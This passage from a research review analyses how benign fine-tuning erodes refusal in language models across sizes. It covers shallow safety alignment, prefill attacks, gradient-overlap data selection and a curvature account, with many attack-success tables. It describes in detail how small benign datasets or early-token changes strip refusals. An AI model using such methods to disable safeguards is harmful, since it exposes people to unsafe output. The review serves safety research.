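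Some of these losses probably came from the format of the answers rather than lost knowledge. Some models trained on code put their answers inside a program, and others replied with a number when the test required a letter, so their answers were marked wrong. Narrow training can make knowledge harder to access without erasing it, and right-or-wrong scores can't be used to distinguish the two.

### Learning rate and batch size can outweigh model size

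Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, showed how strongly the fine-tuning settings affect forgetting. They trained two Llama models on a new task with two sets of settings. The aggressive settings had a high learning rate and a batch size of 128 examples. The gentle ones had a rate 5 to 10 times lower and a batch size of 16 or 32. The new task was either MMLU or IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, and the team measured the average change on five other tests:

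| Model | New task | Settings | Change on new task | Change on other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | MMLU | Aggressive | +4.3 points | −24.0 points |
| Llama-3.2-1B | MMLU | Gentle | +6.2 | −2.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU | Aggressive | +9.3 | −33.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU | Gentle | +12.1 | +0.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | IFEval | Aggressive | +26.3 | −20.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | IFEval | Gentle | +24.6 | −3.9 |
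| Llama-3.1-8B | IFEval | Aggressive | +22.6 | −25.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | IFEval | Gentle | +18.2 | −1.6 |

On MMLU, the gentle settings even produced better results on the new task, so the severe forgetting had brought no benefit. On IFEval, they produced a few points less improvement but avoided most of the damage.

In the same table, the larger model lost less than the smaller one on both tasks under gentle training, but more under aggressive training. It lost more partly because it started with higher scores, as in the BLOOMZ experiment. In the aggressive MMLU runs, the larger model lost 59% of its starting score on the other tests, and the smaller one lost 55%. In the IFEval runs, they lost 44% and 45%. Aggressive training therefore did about the same proportional damage at both sizes, and the larger model had an advantage only under gentle training. This is close to what we would expect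 from the work on lazy learning, but the smaller model also had higher learning rates, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

Joshi and colleagues found the same sensitivity to settings in Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. Even at 14 billion, a high learning rate caused severe forgetting, and a suitable lower one avoided most of it. With settings chosen to balance new learning against forgetting, the larger model forgot less. After training on bar-exam questions, for example, its average score on nine older tests fell by 5.3 points, compared with 9.9 for the smaller model. But it also started with a higher bar-exam score and improved less, by 19.9 points compared with 23.3. A larger model might forget less partly because it can already do more of the new task, so training has less to change.

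The team also tracked how far the weights moved during training, and the distance was not noticeably different in the runs with severe forgetting. This suggests that forgetting depends a good deal on the direction of the movement, which the team did not measure.

### From general knowledge to refusal

In these studies, larger models tend to lose a smaller share of their general knowledge when fine-tuning is moderate, up to about 32 billion parameters. Aggressive fine-tuning can remove this advantage, and a small amount of replay can protect a small model as well as several times more parameters would. None of the studies tested models as large as the leading commercial ones.

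None of these trends across model sizes is based on measurements of refusal. Bethune and colleagues measured how well models predict ordinary text, and Luo and colleagues tested knowledge, reasoning and reading. Harmon and colleagues included a group of tests labelled as safety, and larger models also forgot less on these after reasoning training on little data. But those tests are multiple-choice questions about ethics, law, truthfulness and safety, so a model could answer them all correctly and still write malware on request.

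Refusal may not follow the same trend. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, Joshi and colleagues found that the highest learning rate lowered scores by 3 to 8 points on multiple-choice tests and by 20 to 49 points on tests in which the model had to write its own answers. A model refuses in its own words, so multiple-choice tests may underestimate how fragile refusal is.

Their collection of older tests did include two that measure safety in written answers, one for refusing harmful requests and one for resisting requests designed to get around safety training. These are the falls in score after ordinary fine-tuning with the balanced settings:

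| New task | Refusal, 7B | Refusal, 14B | Resistance, 7B | Resistance, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry questions | 2.1 points | 2.0 | 3.6 | 7.9 |
| Using software tools | 3.5 | 1.7 | 3.9 | 6.2 |
| Bar-exam questions | 12.0 | 6.4 | 10.9 | 17.7 |

The larger model lost less than the smaller one on the refusal test but more on the resistance test. Its higher starting resistance score (32.8 against 21.5) explains some of the difference on that test, but it also lost a slightly larger share of its score. Opposite results on two tests, from only two model sizes, do not establish a trend in either direction.

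## What does shallow alignment predict for larger models?

If safety training changes only the opening of an answer, there is no obvious reason for larger models to lose less safety during fine-tuning. How far into an answer the changes extend depends largely on the training recipe, and developers tend to use similar recipes for every size in a model family. The simplest prediction is therefore that fine-tuning erodes safety by roughly the same amount at every size. This is an inference, because the research behind the account did not compare safety erosion across model sizes. Size could still matter under one version of the account.

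### Where safety training changes a model

The account comes from Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They compared two safety-trained models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-IT, with their base models, which had only been through pretraining. They took 330 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer, and gave both models the request together with the answer up to a certain token. They then measured the KL divergence between the two models' predictions for the next token:

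D_KL = Σ p_aligned(v) log [p_aligned(v) / p_base(v)], summed over every token v in the vocabulary

For example, suppose the safety-trained model starts its answer with "I" 98% of the time and "Sure" 2% of the time, while the base model's figures are 20% and 80%. The divergence is then about 1.5. If the safety-trained model splits 60–40 between two possible words later in the answer and the base model splits 55–45, the divergence there is only 0.005.

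In both families, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than over later ones. Safety training had strongly changed how the models began their answers but had barely changed how they continued a harmful answer already under way.

Post-training seems to affect ordinary answers in a similar way. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) compared three pairs of base and chat models, all with about 7 billion parameters, on 1,000 requests. In the Llama-2 pair, 77.7% of the chat model's tokens were also the base model's top-ranked token. Across the three pairs, only 5% to 7% of tokens fell outside the base model's top three, and the models differed less later in the answer. The tokens that changed most often included "However" and "cannot".

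A change to the opening can be enough to make a model look safe. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When Qi and colleagues made the base models start with a refusal too, most of their harmful answers disappeared:

| Base model | Harmful answers, no fixed opening | Opening with "I apologize, but I cannot" |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 68.6% | 2.1% |
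| Gemma-7B | 85.4% | 1.0% |

Shorter refusals worked less well, but even the weakest brought the rate down to about 16% in Llama and 14% in Gemma. The base models had learned from ordinary text alone to follow an apology with a refusal.

Standard safety training does little to teach a model anything beyond opening its answer to a harmful request with a refusal. The example answers that people write for training rarely start helping with a crime and then switch to refusing. In reinforcement learning, the developer scores answers written by the model itself, and once those reliably open with a refusal, training almost never includes an answer that has already begun to be harmful.

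### Why fine-tuning changes the first tokens most

The fine-tuning loss is a sum over the tokens of each example answer. For each token, the model scores the possible next tokens and converts the scores into probabilities. The slope of the loss with respect to the desired token's score is −(1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives that token. The slope is −0.01 when p is 0.99 and −0.99 when p is 0.01, so training pushes hardest on the tokens to which the model gave low probabilities.

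When the training examples are harmful, the unexpected tokens come at the start, because the model would normally refuse and the example complies. Qi and colleagues found that the loss and its gradient were largest on these first tokens, whose probabilities also changed most. Six gradient steps on harmful examples raised the attack success rate of Llama-2-7B-Chat from 1.5% to 87.9%.

They found the same concentration of large gradients when they trained the model on two harmless datasets. Samsum consists of chat conversations with summaries, and SQL Create Context pairs questions with database queries. The model had learned to open helpful answers with phrases like "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", but the examples went straight to the summary or the query. The model therefore assigned their openings low probability, even though the content was harmless.

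Most of the damage came early:

| Data | Before training | After 10 steps | After more than 600 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL Create Context | 1.5% | 13.6% | 14.9% |
| Samsum | 1.5% | 22.1% | 25.5% |

The first ten steps account for 86% to 90% of the total rise in attack success rate. This fits the idea that a few large updates to the opening tokens cause most of the harm. It would also help explain how Guo and colleagues removed most of a model's refusals with only 100 benign examples.

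But this explanation doesn't cover why benign examples, which change how the model opens its answers to harmless requests, also affect its answers to harmful ones. Qi and colleagues suggest "over-generalization (or catastrophic forgetting)" as the link. On this reading, forgetting is how fine-tuning damages the part of the behaviour that shallow alignment identifies as fragile.

### Holding the first tokens in place

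Large gradients on the first tokens don't prove that changes to those tokens make a model less safe, so Qi and colleagues designed a fine-tuning loss that limits how much the first tokens' probabilities can change. If the model stays safe when fine-tuned with this loss, those changes probably cause the damage in ordinary fine-tuning.

For each training example, the new loss is

L = − Σ (2/β_t) log σ(β_t log r_t), summed over the tokens t of the answer

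Here r_t is the probability that the model being trained gives to token t, divided by the probability that the original safety-trained model gave it. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant β_t sets how strongly the loss limits change at position t.

The gradient shows how the resistance works. It equals the ordinary fine-tuning gradient for that token multiplied by

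w_t = 2 / (1 + r_t^β_t)

At the start of training, r_t and w_t are both 1, so the token gets its ordinary gradient. As the token becomes more probable, its weight falls. The team set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second to fifth, and 0.1 for the rest. When a token has become ten times more probable, it gets 2% of its ordinary gradient if β is 2 and 89% if β is 0.1. This keeps the first five tokens much closer to their starting point, while the rest of the answer can change almost freely.

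The main results look like strong support for the shallow alignment explanation. With the new loss, the attack success rate of Llama-2-7B-Chat was 3.2% instead of 23.4% after training on Samsum, 3.2% instead of 15.4% after SQL Create Context, and 2.0% instead of 3.3% after GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The model learned the first two tasks almost as well as it did with ordinary training, but its accuracy on GSM8K was 37.4% instead of 41.7%.

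However, the constrained runs also used warm-up, which means that the learning rate rose gradually over the first ten steps. The ordinary runs did not. When the team tested the two changes separately, warm-up turned out to matter a great deal:

| Data | Ordinary loss | Ordinary loss with warm-up | Constrained loss | Constrained loss with warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsum | 23.4% | 3.8% | 23.1% | 3.2% |
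| SQL Create Context | 15.4% | 3.3% | 2.0% | 3.2% |
| GSM8K | 3.3% | 2.9% | 3.1% | 2.0% |
| Harmful examples | 88.9% | 89.4% | 29.1% | 4.6% |

The causal test works well for the harmful examples. The constraint alone prevented most of the damage, while warm-up alone did nothing. Token position also mattered. When the team used the weak setting of 0.1 for every token, the attack success rate was 86.2% even with warm-up.

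The benign results are much less clear. Warm-up alone prevented nearly all the damage from Samsum, while the constraint alone prevented almost none, possibly because it has no effect until the probabilities have moved, so the first steps can do their damage before then. But warm-up makes the early updates smaller for every token, so its success shows that the damage happens early in training, not where in the answer it happens. Only the SQL result, where the constraint worked by itself, directly supports the claim that benign fine-tuning erodes safety through the first tokens. GSM8K caused too little damage to tell.

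The Gemma results are also inconclusive. The team trained Gemma at a quarter of Llama's learning rate, and its attack success rate stayed below 3% after ordinary training on all three benign datasets, so the constraint had almost nothing to prevent.

Warm-up protected refusal during fine-tuning on Samsum without making the summaries worse. Fine-tuning settings can therefore distort a comparison of refusal between model sizes, as they can for general knowledge.

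### Making the safety training deeper

In a second experiment, Qi and colleagues tested the account by trying to make the alignment deeper. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on 256 harmful requests. Half the time, the training text was up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer followed by an abrupt refusal; otherwise it was an ordinary refusal. This training raised the KL divergence from the base model at token positions well beyond the first few.

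The deepened model lost less safety during benign fine-tuning, even without warm-up. Its attack success rate was 2.1% after Samsum, 3.8% after SQL Create Context and 0.9% after GSM8K. These results are better evidence about benign data than those from the constrained loss. However, the model had received more safety training as well as deeper training, and the experiment lacks a comparison model trained on the same number of ordinary refusals.

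Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) make a comparison of that kind in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, though they did not fine-tune the models on benign data afterwards. They tested whether Llama-2-7B-Chat would continue a harmful answer that was already 25 tokens long. Extra training on ordinary refusals did not make the model's safety deep, since it still continued the answer 75% of the time. After training on answers that turn back into refusals, it did so 4% of the time.

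Deeper safety training doesn't by itself protect a model from benign fine-tuning. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of Gemma-2-9B that had received this kind of training. Before fine-tuning, the model refused to continue about 90% of harmful answers that were already 100 tokens long. After about 50 steps of training on Alpaca, it refused only 10%. This is compatible with the result for Llama, which concerns harmful requests with no answer supplied, because a model could lose its ability to stop partway through a harmful answer and still refuse at the start. An internal signal that the text was harmful survived fine-tuning, which bears on whether fine-tuning erases refusal or only suppresses it.

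### Why safety training might stop early

Lyu and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why safety training tends to be shallow. They start from what they call autoregressive consistency, a model's tendency to continue an answer as it began. The base model has the strict form of this property if, for any small number ε, there is a position t_c in the answer after which the model always gives the actual next token a probability above 1 − ε. They assume this holds for both refusals and harmful answers.

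The argument then has four steps:

1. **A confident prediction is hard to move.** Let A be the matrix that records how each next-token probability responds to a small change in each of the model's scores. If the model gives one token a probability above 1 − ε, the overall size of A (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is less than √(2ε).
2. **The weights therefore have little influence on late tokens.** If C is an upper limit on how strongly the scores respond to the weights, the late probabilities respond with a strength below C√(2ε).
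3. **One training step changes late predictions only slightly.** To a first approximation, the change is less than ηC√(2ε) times the length of the loss gradient. Early tokens, about which the model is less certain, have no such limit.
4. **The same holds for the next step.** The late predictions have barely changed, so the model is still nearly as confident about them, and the argument can be repeated.

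According to the theorem, safety training changes the early tokens and leaves later predictions close to the base model's. The theorem covers both training on example refusals and direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of good and bad answers to make the good one more probable relative to the bad one. The result holds only if the learning rate is small enough for the number of steps and the gradients and curvature stay within fixed limits.

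The main weakness is the first assumption. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the average probability of the actual next token rose sharply after the opening, but only to about 0.5. The factor √(2ε) is 0.14 when ε = 0.01, but it rises to 1 when ε = 0.5, and the bound then no longer restricts anything. Lyu and colleagues therefore describe their measurements as support for a softer version of the property.

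*Nudging* (2024) provides some independent support for that softer version. It compared base and chat versions of Llama-2-70B, Gemma-2-27B and OLMo-7B and found that they disagreed more often where the base model was uncertain. Positions where the base model's top choice had a probability below 0.5 made up 11% of the text but included over 80% of the places where post-training had made a substantial difference. The three models come from different families, so comparing them can't show an effect of size.

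*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) gives a different reason for the same concentration. Because early tokens influence every later prediction, they receive gradient from many terms of the loss, while the signal for later tokens is diluted across a longer context. If that is right, training would favour the opening tokens even when the base model isn't especially confident about what follows.

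### How much depends on the recipe

Neither explanation makes shallow alignment inevitable. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, trained three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters with standard DPO and with a staged version. The staged version divides the examples into three groups, from easy to hard, and after each stage makes the newly trained model the reference point for the next. At each position in an unsafe answer, the team measured

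δ(t) = log p_before(y_t) − log p_after(y_t)

A positive value means safety training made the unsafe token less likely. The total suppression over the answer was about three times larger with the staged recipe. The average between positions 20 and 100 rose from 3.3 to 9.0.

Even the lower figure, 3.3, means that a typical unsafe token became about 27 times less likely, assuming natural logarithms. This is hard to reconcile with DPO leaving late tokens almost unchanged, so the theorem's conditions probably did not hold in these runs. One likely reason is that DPO directly lowers the probability of the whole unsafe answer, including its later tokens.

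Models that reason before answering further complicate the prediction. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) reports that safety training based on a model's reasoning produces a high KL divergence throughout the model's answers to safety-related requests. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess a request before deciding. The divergence spreads across the assessment, peaks around the decision and then fades. In such a model, the safety training reaches well past the first few tokens, but the rest of the answer still depends heavily on one short passage.

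### From depth to size

These results suggest that the depth of safety training depends more on the training data and method than on the number of parameters. A small and a large model that share the same data and method should therefore have safety training of roughly the same depth. If fine-tuning then disturbs the opening tokens of their responses equally, they should lose roughly the same amount of safety.

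The trend could also get worse with size. Larger models generally predict text better, so they may be more confident about how an answer continues once it has begun. By the reasoning behind the theorem, safety training would then affect later tokens even less. The theorem guarantees that late predictions stay within a tolerance ε₂ for an amount of training proportional to √(ε + ε₂) − √ε. With ε₂ = 0.1, this allows more than three times as much training at ε = 0.01 as at ε = 0.5. But the limits on gradients and curvature may also change with size, and Lyu and colleagues did not compare sizes, so the theorem does not predict a trend.

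Greater consistency would have a second effect, which can go either way. Let q be the share of harmful requests to which the fine-tuned model opens with compliance. Let a be the chance that such an opening leads to a harmful answer, and b the chance that a refusal opening does. Then

ASR = qa + (1 − q)b

A more consistent model has a higher a, because it follows through on compliance, and a lower b, because it also follows through on refusal. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a is 80% and b is 5% in a small model, while a large one has 95% and 1%:

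| Share of compliant openings (q) | ASR, small model | ASR, large model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.5% | 10.4% |
| 20% | 20.0% | 19.8% |
| 60% | 50.0% | 57.4% |

The larger model is slightly safer when fine-tuning does little damage to the openings of responses, but less safe when the damage is heavy. Safety that stays flat across model sizes after light fine-tuning could therefore decline with size as fine-tuning becomes more aggressive.

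The weakest part of the prediction is its assumption that q is the same at both sizes. If benign data change refusals through interference, as Qi and colleagues suggest, the arguments about forgetting apply to the opening tokens too. A larger model might keep how it learns to open a summary more separate from how it opens a refusal, and so lose less safety even though its safety training was just as shallow. A falling trend would therefore count against the simple version of shallow alignment, but not against a version in which the model forgets how to open a refusal.

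The available comparisons across sizes test this prediction only indirectly. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, found that in most open-weight families, models of different sizes were about equally likely to continue a harmful opening, while in one family larger models were more likely to do so. But most of the rates were close to 100%, so a difference between sizes would be hard to detect.

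Kumar and colleagues also trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. With standard DPO, the larger models gave harmful answers more often. With the staged recipe, the rate of harmful answers stayed between 2% and 8% at all three sizes, and the advantage over standard DPO grew from 1.6 percentage points in the smallest model to 29 in the largest. This suggests that whether harmful answers increase with model size can depend on the training recipe. But the team ran each combination once and did not fine-tune the models afterwards. They also started from public versions with refusal already removed, and the 8-billion-parameter version came from a different publisher than the smaller two, which could account for some of the apparent effect of size.

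No one appears to have published token-by-token measurements of safety training at several sizes of one model family. The nearest comparison is in fiction, where *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) measures how far models from three families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, fall short of human writers in uncertainty. Post-training added less to this gap in larger models. This might mean that post-training changes larger models less, but the measurements don't cover refusals or show where in a text the changes occur.

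The missing measurement would be fairly simple. Researchers could take a model family trained with one recipe, give every size the same harmful answers, and calculate what share of the total KL divergence falls on the first five tokens. If that share stayed constant while safety erosion decreased with size, differences in alignment depth could not explain the decrease.

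## What does gradient overlap predict for larger models?

Gradient overlap by itself is compatible with any trend across model sizes. If updates from harmless data point less towards harmful behaviour in larger models, fine-tuning should erode less safety as models grow. If the overlap stays the same or increases, so should the erosion. To find out which happens, researchers would have to measure the overlap at several sizes of one model family, and most measurements so far come from models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

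### Harmless examples that act like harmful ones

Some harmless examples damage refusal far more than others. To find out why, He, Xia and Henderson (*What is in Your Safe Data?*, 2024) compared harmless training examples with openly harmful ones in representation space and gradient space. In **representation space**, each example is represented by the list of numbers that the model's last layer produces after processing it, and two examples are close if their lists are similar. In **gradient space**, each example is represented by the change it would make to the weights, so two examples are close if training on them would change the weights in similar directions.

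The team fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 examples that resembled the harmful ones, and separately on 100 random examples from the same dataset. Before training, the model gave no fully harmful answers to 520 harmful requests. These are the attack success rates afterwards, averaged over five runs:

| Training data | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random examples | 13.0% | 8.2% |
| 100 examples chosen by representation | 71.0% | 31.8% |
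| 100 examples chosen by gradient | 66.5% | 53.3% |
| Whole dataset | 34.6% | 44.8% |

On Alpaca, the rate was 13% with random selection and 71% with the most damaging selection. On Dolly, the rates were 8.2% and 53.3%. Training on 100 openly harmful examples gave a rate of 65.8%, so a small harmless dataset can do as much damage as a harmful one.

However, similarity to harmful examples was not enough to predict the damage. When the team ranked Dolly by gradient similarity to harmful examples alone, the most similar examples produced an attack success rate of 4.9% and the least similar 47.9%, the reverse of what simple overlap predicts. The ranking worked only when it also accounted for the gradients of refusals.

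The likely reason is that a model's behaviour depends on how probable a harmful answer is relative to a refusal. Let g_b and g_h be the gradients on a benign and a harmful example, as before, and let g_r be the gradient on a refusal. To a first approximation, one step on the benign example changes the logarithm of that ratio by

η (g_b · g_h − g_b · g_r)

The product g_b · g_h is the gradient overlap, and g_b · g_r is the interference that causes forgetting, which does damage when it is negative. A ranking that uses both products can succeed because of either one, so its success isn't evidence for overlap over forgetting.

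Random examples had an average cosine of about −0.04 with the harmful gradients, so training on them should have made harmful answers slightly less likely, yet it raised the attack success rate. The formula allows this if the examples lowered the probability of refusals even more, but in that case the damage comes from forgetting. Lists and school math problems, which did more damage than random examples, had positive cosines of 0.05 and 0.01. These are small, since even a cosine of 0.05 corresponds to an angle of 87 degrees, which is nearly perpendicular.

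Lists also fit the shallow alignment account. He et al. suggest that answers beginning with "1." may teach the model to open with something other than an apology. This experiment therefore gives some support to all three explanations.

### Drift towards a danger direction

The cosines describe a single step at the start of training, while Wang and colleagues followed the weights throughout training. They first fine-tuned a model on harmful examples and defined the resulting change in its weights as a "danger direction". They obtained a safety direction in the same way from extra safety training. To check the danger direction, they moved the original weights along it without further training, and the model became less safe.

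They then fine-tuned on harmless data and measured how far the weights had moved along each direction. In all six combinations of three models (7 to 8 billion parameters) and two datasets, the weights moved steadily along the danger direction but barely moved along the safety direction. With more data, the weights moved farther and safety fell more. As the number of Alpaca examples rose from 3,000 to 50,000, the final distance along one danger direction grew from about 8 to 12, and Qwen3-8B's safety score fell from 3.8 to −0.3.

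The safety score did not fall in proportion to how far the weights drifted. In Qwen3-8B trained on Dolly, the weights moved 6 units along the danger direction while the score fell only from 5 to 4. The drift then slowed, but the score dropped below 1. It may therefore take a certain amount of movement to make a model much less safe.

The drift may not be specific to danger. The danger direction and the harmless updates both came from training on example answers, while the safety direction came from preference training. Any two rounds of training on example answers might move the weights in partly the same direction, whatever the answers contain. A useful control would be a direction from training on unrelated harmless data. If the weights moved just as far along that direction, the drift would reflect fine-tuning in general.

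The team also scored each harmless example by how much it would push the weights towards danger instead of safety. They then fine-tuned models with LoRA on groups of 1,000 examples, ranked from riskiest to safest. When examples were ranked by the team's score, the attack success rate fell steadily from group to group in 10 of 12 tests. When they were ranked by the gradient measure from He and colleagues, the rate fell steadily in only one of six. On Qwen3-8B with Dolly, the riskiest group by that measure produced a rate of 3.5%, and the safest produced 15.6%. Gradient overlap with a few harmful examples at the start of training seems unreliable as a guide outside the conditions He and colleagues tested.

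### The same examples in larger models

Both teams reused their rankings on larger models. He and colleagues took the examples they had chosen with the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 and trained the 13-billion-parameter version on them, with the same settings:

| Training data (100 examples) | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, random | 13.0% | 28.8% |
| Alpaca, chosen by representation | 71.0% | 71.8% |
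| Alpaca, chosen by gradient | 66.5% | 61.8% |
| Dolly, random | 8.2% | 19.7% |
| Dolly, chosen by representation | 31.8% | 63.1% |
| Dolly, chosen by gradient | 53.3% | 64.3% |
| Openly harmful | 65.8% | 65.2% |

Both models started at or close to zero. The larger one lost more safety in five of the six benign comparisons, although one of those gaps is less than a point. After training on random Alpaca examples, the gap is 15.8 points, almost three times its standard error of about 5.4. The gap for random Dolly examples is less than twice its standard error. The chosen examples clearly reduce safety in both models, so part of their effect seems to come from the data rather than from one particular model.

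Wang and colleagues found the opposite trend. They ranked Dolly with Qwen3-8B and then trained two larger Qwen3 models on the same kind of groups:

| Model | Riskiest group | Safest group | Average of all five groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 71.3% | 2.6% | 24.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 55.1% | 7.1% | 20.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 28.9% | 2.0% | 10.3% |

The average falls as well as the riskiest group, which makes a real effect of size more likely. The fall in the riskiest group alone could mean that the small model's ranking suits the larger models less well, but a poor ranking mostly moves damaging examples from one group to another, so it should affect the average much less. However, the team does not give the larger models' rates before fine-tuning. It also used LoRA with the same rank throughout, which trains a smaller share of the weights in a larger model.

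The two comparisons differ in model family, training method and amount of data, any of which could explain why they disagree. Neither team measured overlap in the larger models, so the results show how much safety those models lost but not whether overlap caused the difference.

### What random updates would predict

In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues reject a simple geometric argument that suggests larger models should be safer. In this argument, refusal depends on only d directions in the space of a model's n weights, and training on harmless data moves the weights in a random direction. On average, a share d/n of the update's squared length then falls within the directions that refusal depends on. If d is 1,000, this overlap is one part in a million for a model with 1 billion parameters and one part in 10 million for a model with 10 billion.

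To turn overlap into lost safety, the team uses the Fisher information matrix, F. This matrix records how strongly the model's output probabilities, here on safety examples, respond when the weights move in a given direction. For a small change in the weights, Δθ, the loss of safety is approximately

½ Δθᵀ F Δθ

Here the loss of safety is the average KL divergence between the original model's answers and the fine-tuned model's. If all d sensitive directions have the same sensitivity λ and the other directions have none, a random step of length s costs on average

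s²λd / 2n

The prediction of a tenfold fall assumes that only n changes between the small and the large model. If other quantities grow as well, the result can be quite different:

| What becomes ten times larger | Expected loss of safety |
|---|---|
| n | One tenth |
| n and d | Unchanged |
| n and s² | Unchanged |
| n, d and s² | Ten times as large |

A larger model might well have more sensitive directions, since it can represent more kinds of harmful request. The step length is also unlikely to stay the same as models grow. AdamW, a common training algorithm, moves every weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, however small its gradient. At the same learning rate, a model with ten times as many weights has a squared step length about ten times as large, which cancels the benefit of size. The lower learning rates common for larger models would restore some of that benefit.

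The argument also assumes a static geometry, in which the sensitive directions and their sensitivity stay the same as the weights move.

Springer and colleagues reject the random model because harmless data often damage safety, sometimes within a few steps, and the amount of damage varies greatly between datasets. They also cite earlier work in which changing a particular 3% of the weights destroyed a model's safety, while changing a random 3% had almost no effect. This is good evidence that the updates are not random. But it doesn't show what makes them harmful, because a gradient that points into the sensitive directions from the first step would produce the same results.

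### How curvature could bend the path

Their own explanation covers the harder case, in which the first gradient misses the sensitive directions almost completely. It requires three things to be true:

1. **Safety depends on few directions.** Moving along them changes the model's answers to harmful requests sharply, while moving along the others changes little.
2. **The first step is nearly harmless.** The gradient on the user's data is almost perpendicular to the sensitive directions.
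3. **The path curves.** As the weights move, the gradient turns towards the sensitive directions.

Let g be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the start and H its Hessian. After training for a time t, measured as the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, the weights have moved by approximately

−tg + (t²/2)Hg

The term −tg is a straight line along the first gradient. It does almost no damage if g is perpendicular to the sensitive directions. But Hg, which describes how the gradient changes along the way, can point into them even when g does not. Let γ be the size of the part of Hg that does so, weighted by sensitivity. The movement that matters for safety then grows as γt²/2. The loss of safety grows with the square of this movement, so it is approximately

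γ²t⁴ / 8

Under this fourth-power law, doubling the training time multiplies the loss by 16. It would multiply the loss by only 4 if there were direct overlap from the first step.

A model with two weights shows how this works. Suppose that refusal depends on v but not on u, and that the fine-tuning loss is −u + uv. At u = 0 and v = 0 the gradient is (−1, 0), so the first step changes only u. But once u is above zero, the gradient for v is no longer zero, and v starts to move:

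| Training time | u | v | Loss of safety (v²/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | −0.005 | 0.0000125 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | −0.02 | 0.0002 |
| 0.4 | 0.41 | −0.08 | 0.003 |

A defence that checked only the first gradient would consider this training safe.

The general proof has a gap. It subtracts an error of order t³ from a main term of order t⁴, and for small t the error can be larger than the main term. At t = 0.1, with equal constants, it is ten times as large. The law applies only to early training, where t is small, so it is better treated as an estimate that holds when the error is small relative to the main term than as a guaranteed minimum.

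Measurements taken during training give the law mixed support. Qwen3-8B's late collapse fits the law's prediction of a slow start followed by rapid damage. But its weights moved fastest along the danger direction at the beginning, whereas curvature alone would make that movement start slowly. In Qi and colleagues' experiments on shallow alignment, most of the damage from two harmless datasets came in the first ten steps, which also looks more like direct overlap. These comparisons are loose because neither team measured movement along the sensitive directions that the theory defines.

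### Tests on two small models

Springer and colleagues tested their account on Qwen3-1.7B and LLaMA-3.2-3B. They fine-tuned each model on seven datasets, both with LoRA and by training all the weights. A judge model graded the answers to 520 harmful requests for harmfulness on the usual scale from 1 to 5. "Alpaca, chosen" is a set of 100 harmless examples that He and colleagues selected with Llama-2-7B-Chat.

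| Training data | Qwen, full | LLaMA, full | Qwen, LoRA | LLaMA, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| Samsum | 2.15 | 1.77 | 2.07 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, random | 2.92 | 1.76 | 2.68 | 1.31 |
| GSM8K | 3.42 | 1.38 | 3.63 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, chosen | 3.68 | 3.70 | 3.15 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.82 | 3.94 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 | 3.92 | 2.46 |
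| Openly harmful | 3.98 | 4.51 | 4.55 | 4.89 |

For each fine-tuned model, the team calculated an overlap score, which uses the Fisher matrix to estimate how far the weights moved along the sensitive directions. After full fine-tuning, the score was clearly higher for the financial, medical and openly harmful data than for the ordinary harmless datasets. This pattern matches the harmfulness grades fairly well.

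The chosen Alpaca examples were the exception. They did about as much damage as the bad medical advice, but their overlap score was not clearly different from that of the harmless datasets. The team suggests that noise in its approximation, or the variety of topics in Alpaca, may be responsible. This failure matters because the account is meant to explain how examples with harmless content can badly damage safety. The damage from the financial and medical datasets is less surprising, since they contain bad advice.

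Under LoRA, the overlap score did not clearly track harmfulness. The team attributes this to LoRA adding new dominant directions to the weights, which makes a Fisher matrix from the original model a poor guide. Fine-tuning LLaMA-3.2-3B on Samsum and GSM8K with LoRA also did not damage its safety, although some damage should be unavoidable according to the account.

Even the positive result is weak evidence about curvature. The overlap score depends on where the weights end up, and they could have got there by a straight or a curved path. The score also rises when the weights move further in every direction, so a more disruptive dataset could score higher even if its effect isn't specific to safety. The team did not estimate γ because it judged that this would take too much compute.

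The evidence that safety depends on few directions has a similar limit. The team estimated the Fisher matrix for each part of the model from 100 safe answers. If each answer contributes one gradient, the matrix can have at most 100 sensitive directions, even if the model has more. The measured sensitivity was concentrated in a few of these, which supports the idea, but 100 samples can't show how d changes with model size.

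The table doesn't isolate the effect of model size either, because the two models come from different companies and the team trained the smaller one at twice the learning rate.

### Are there separate safety directions?

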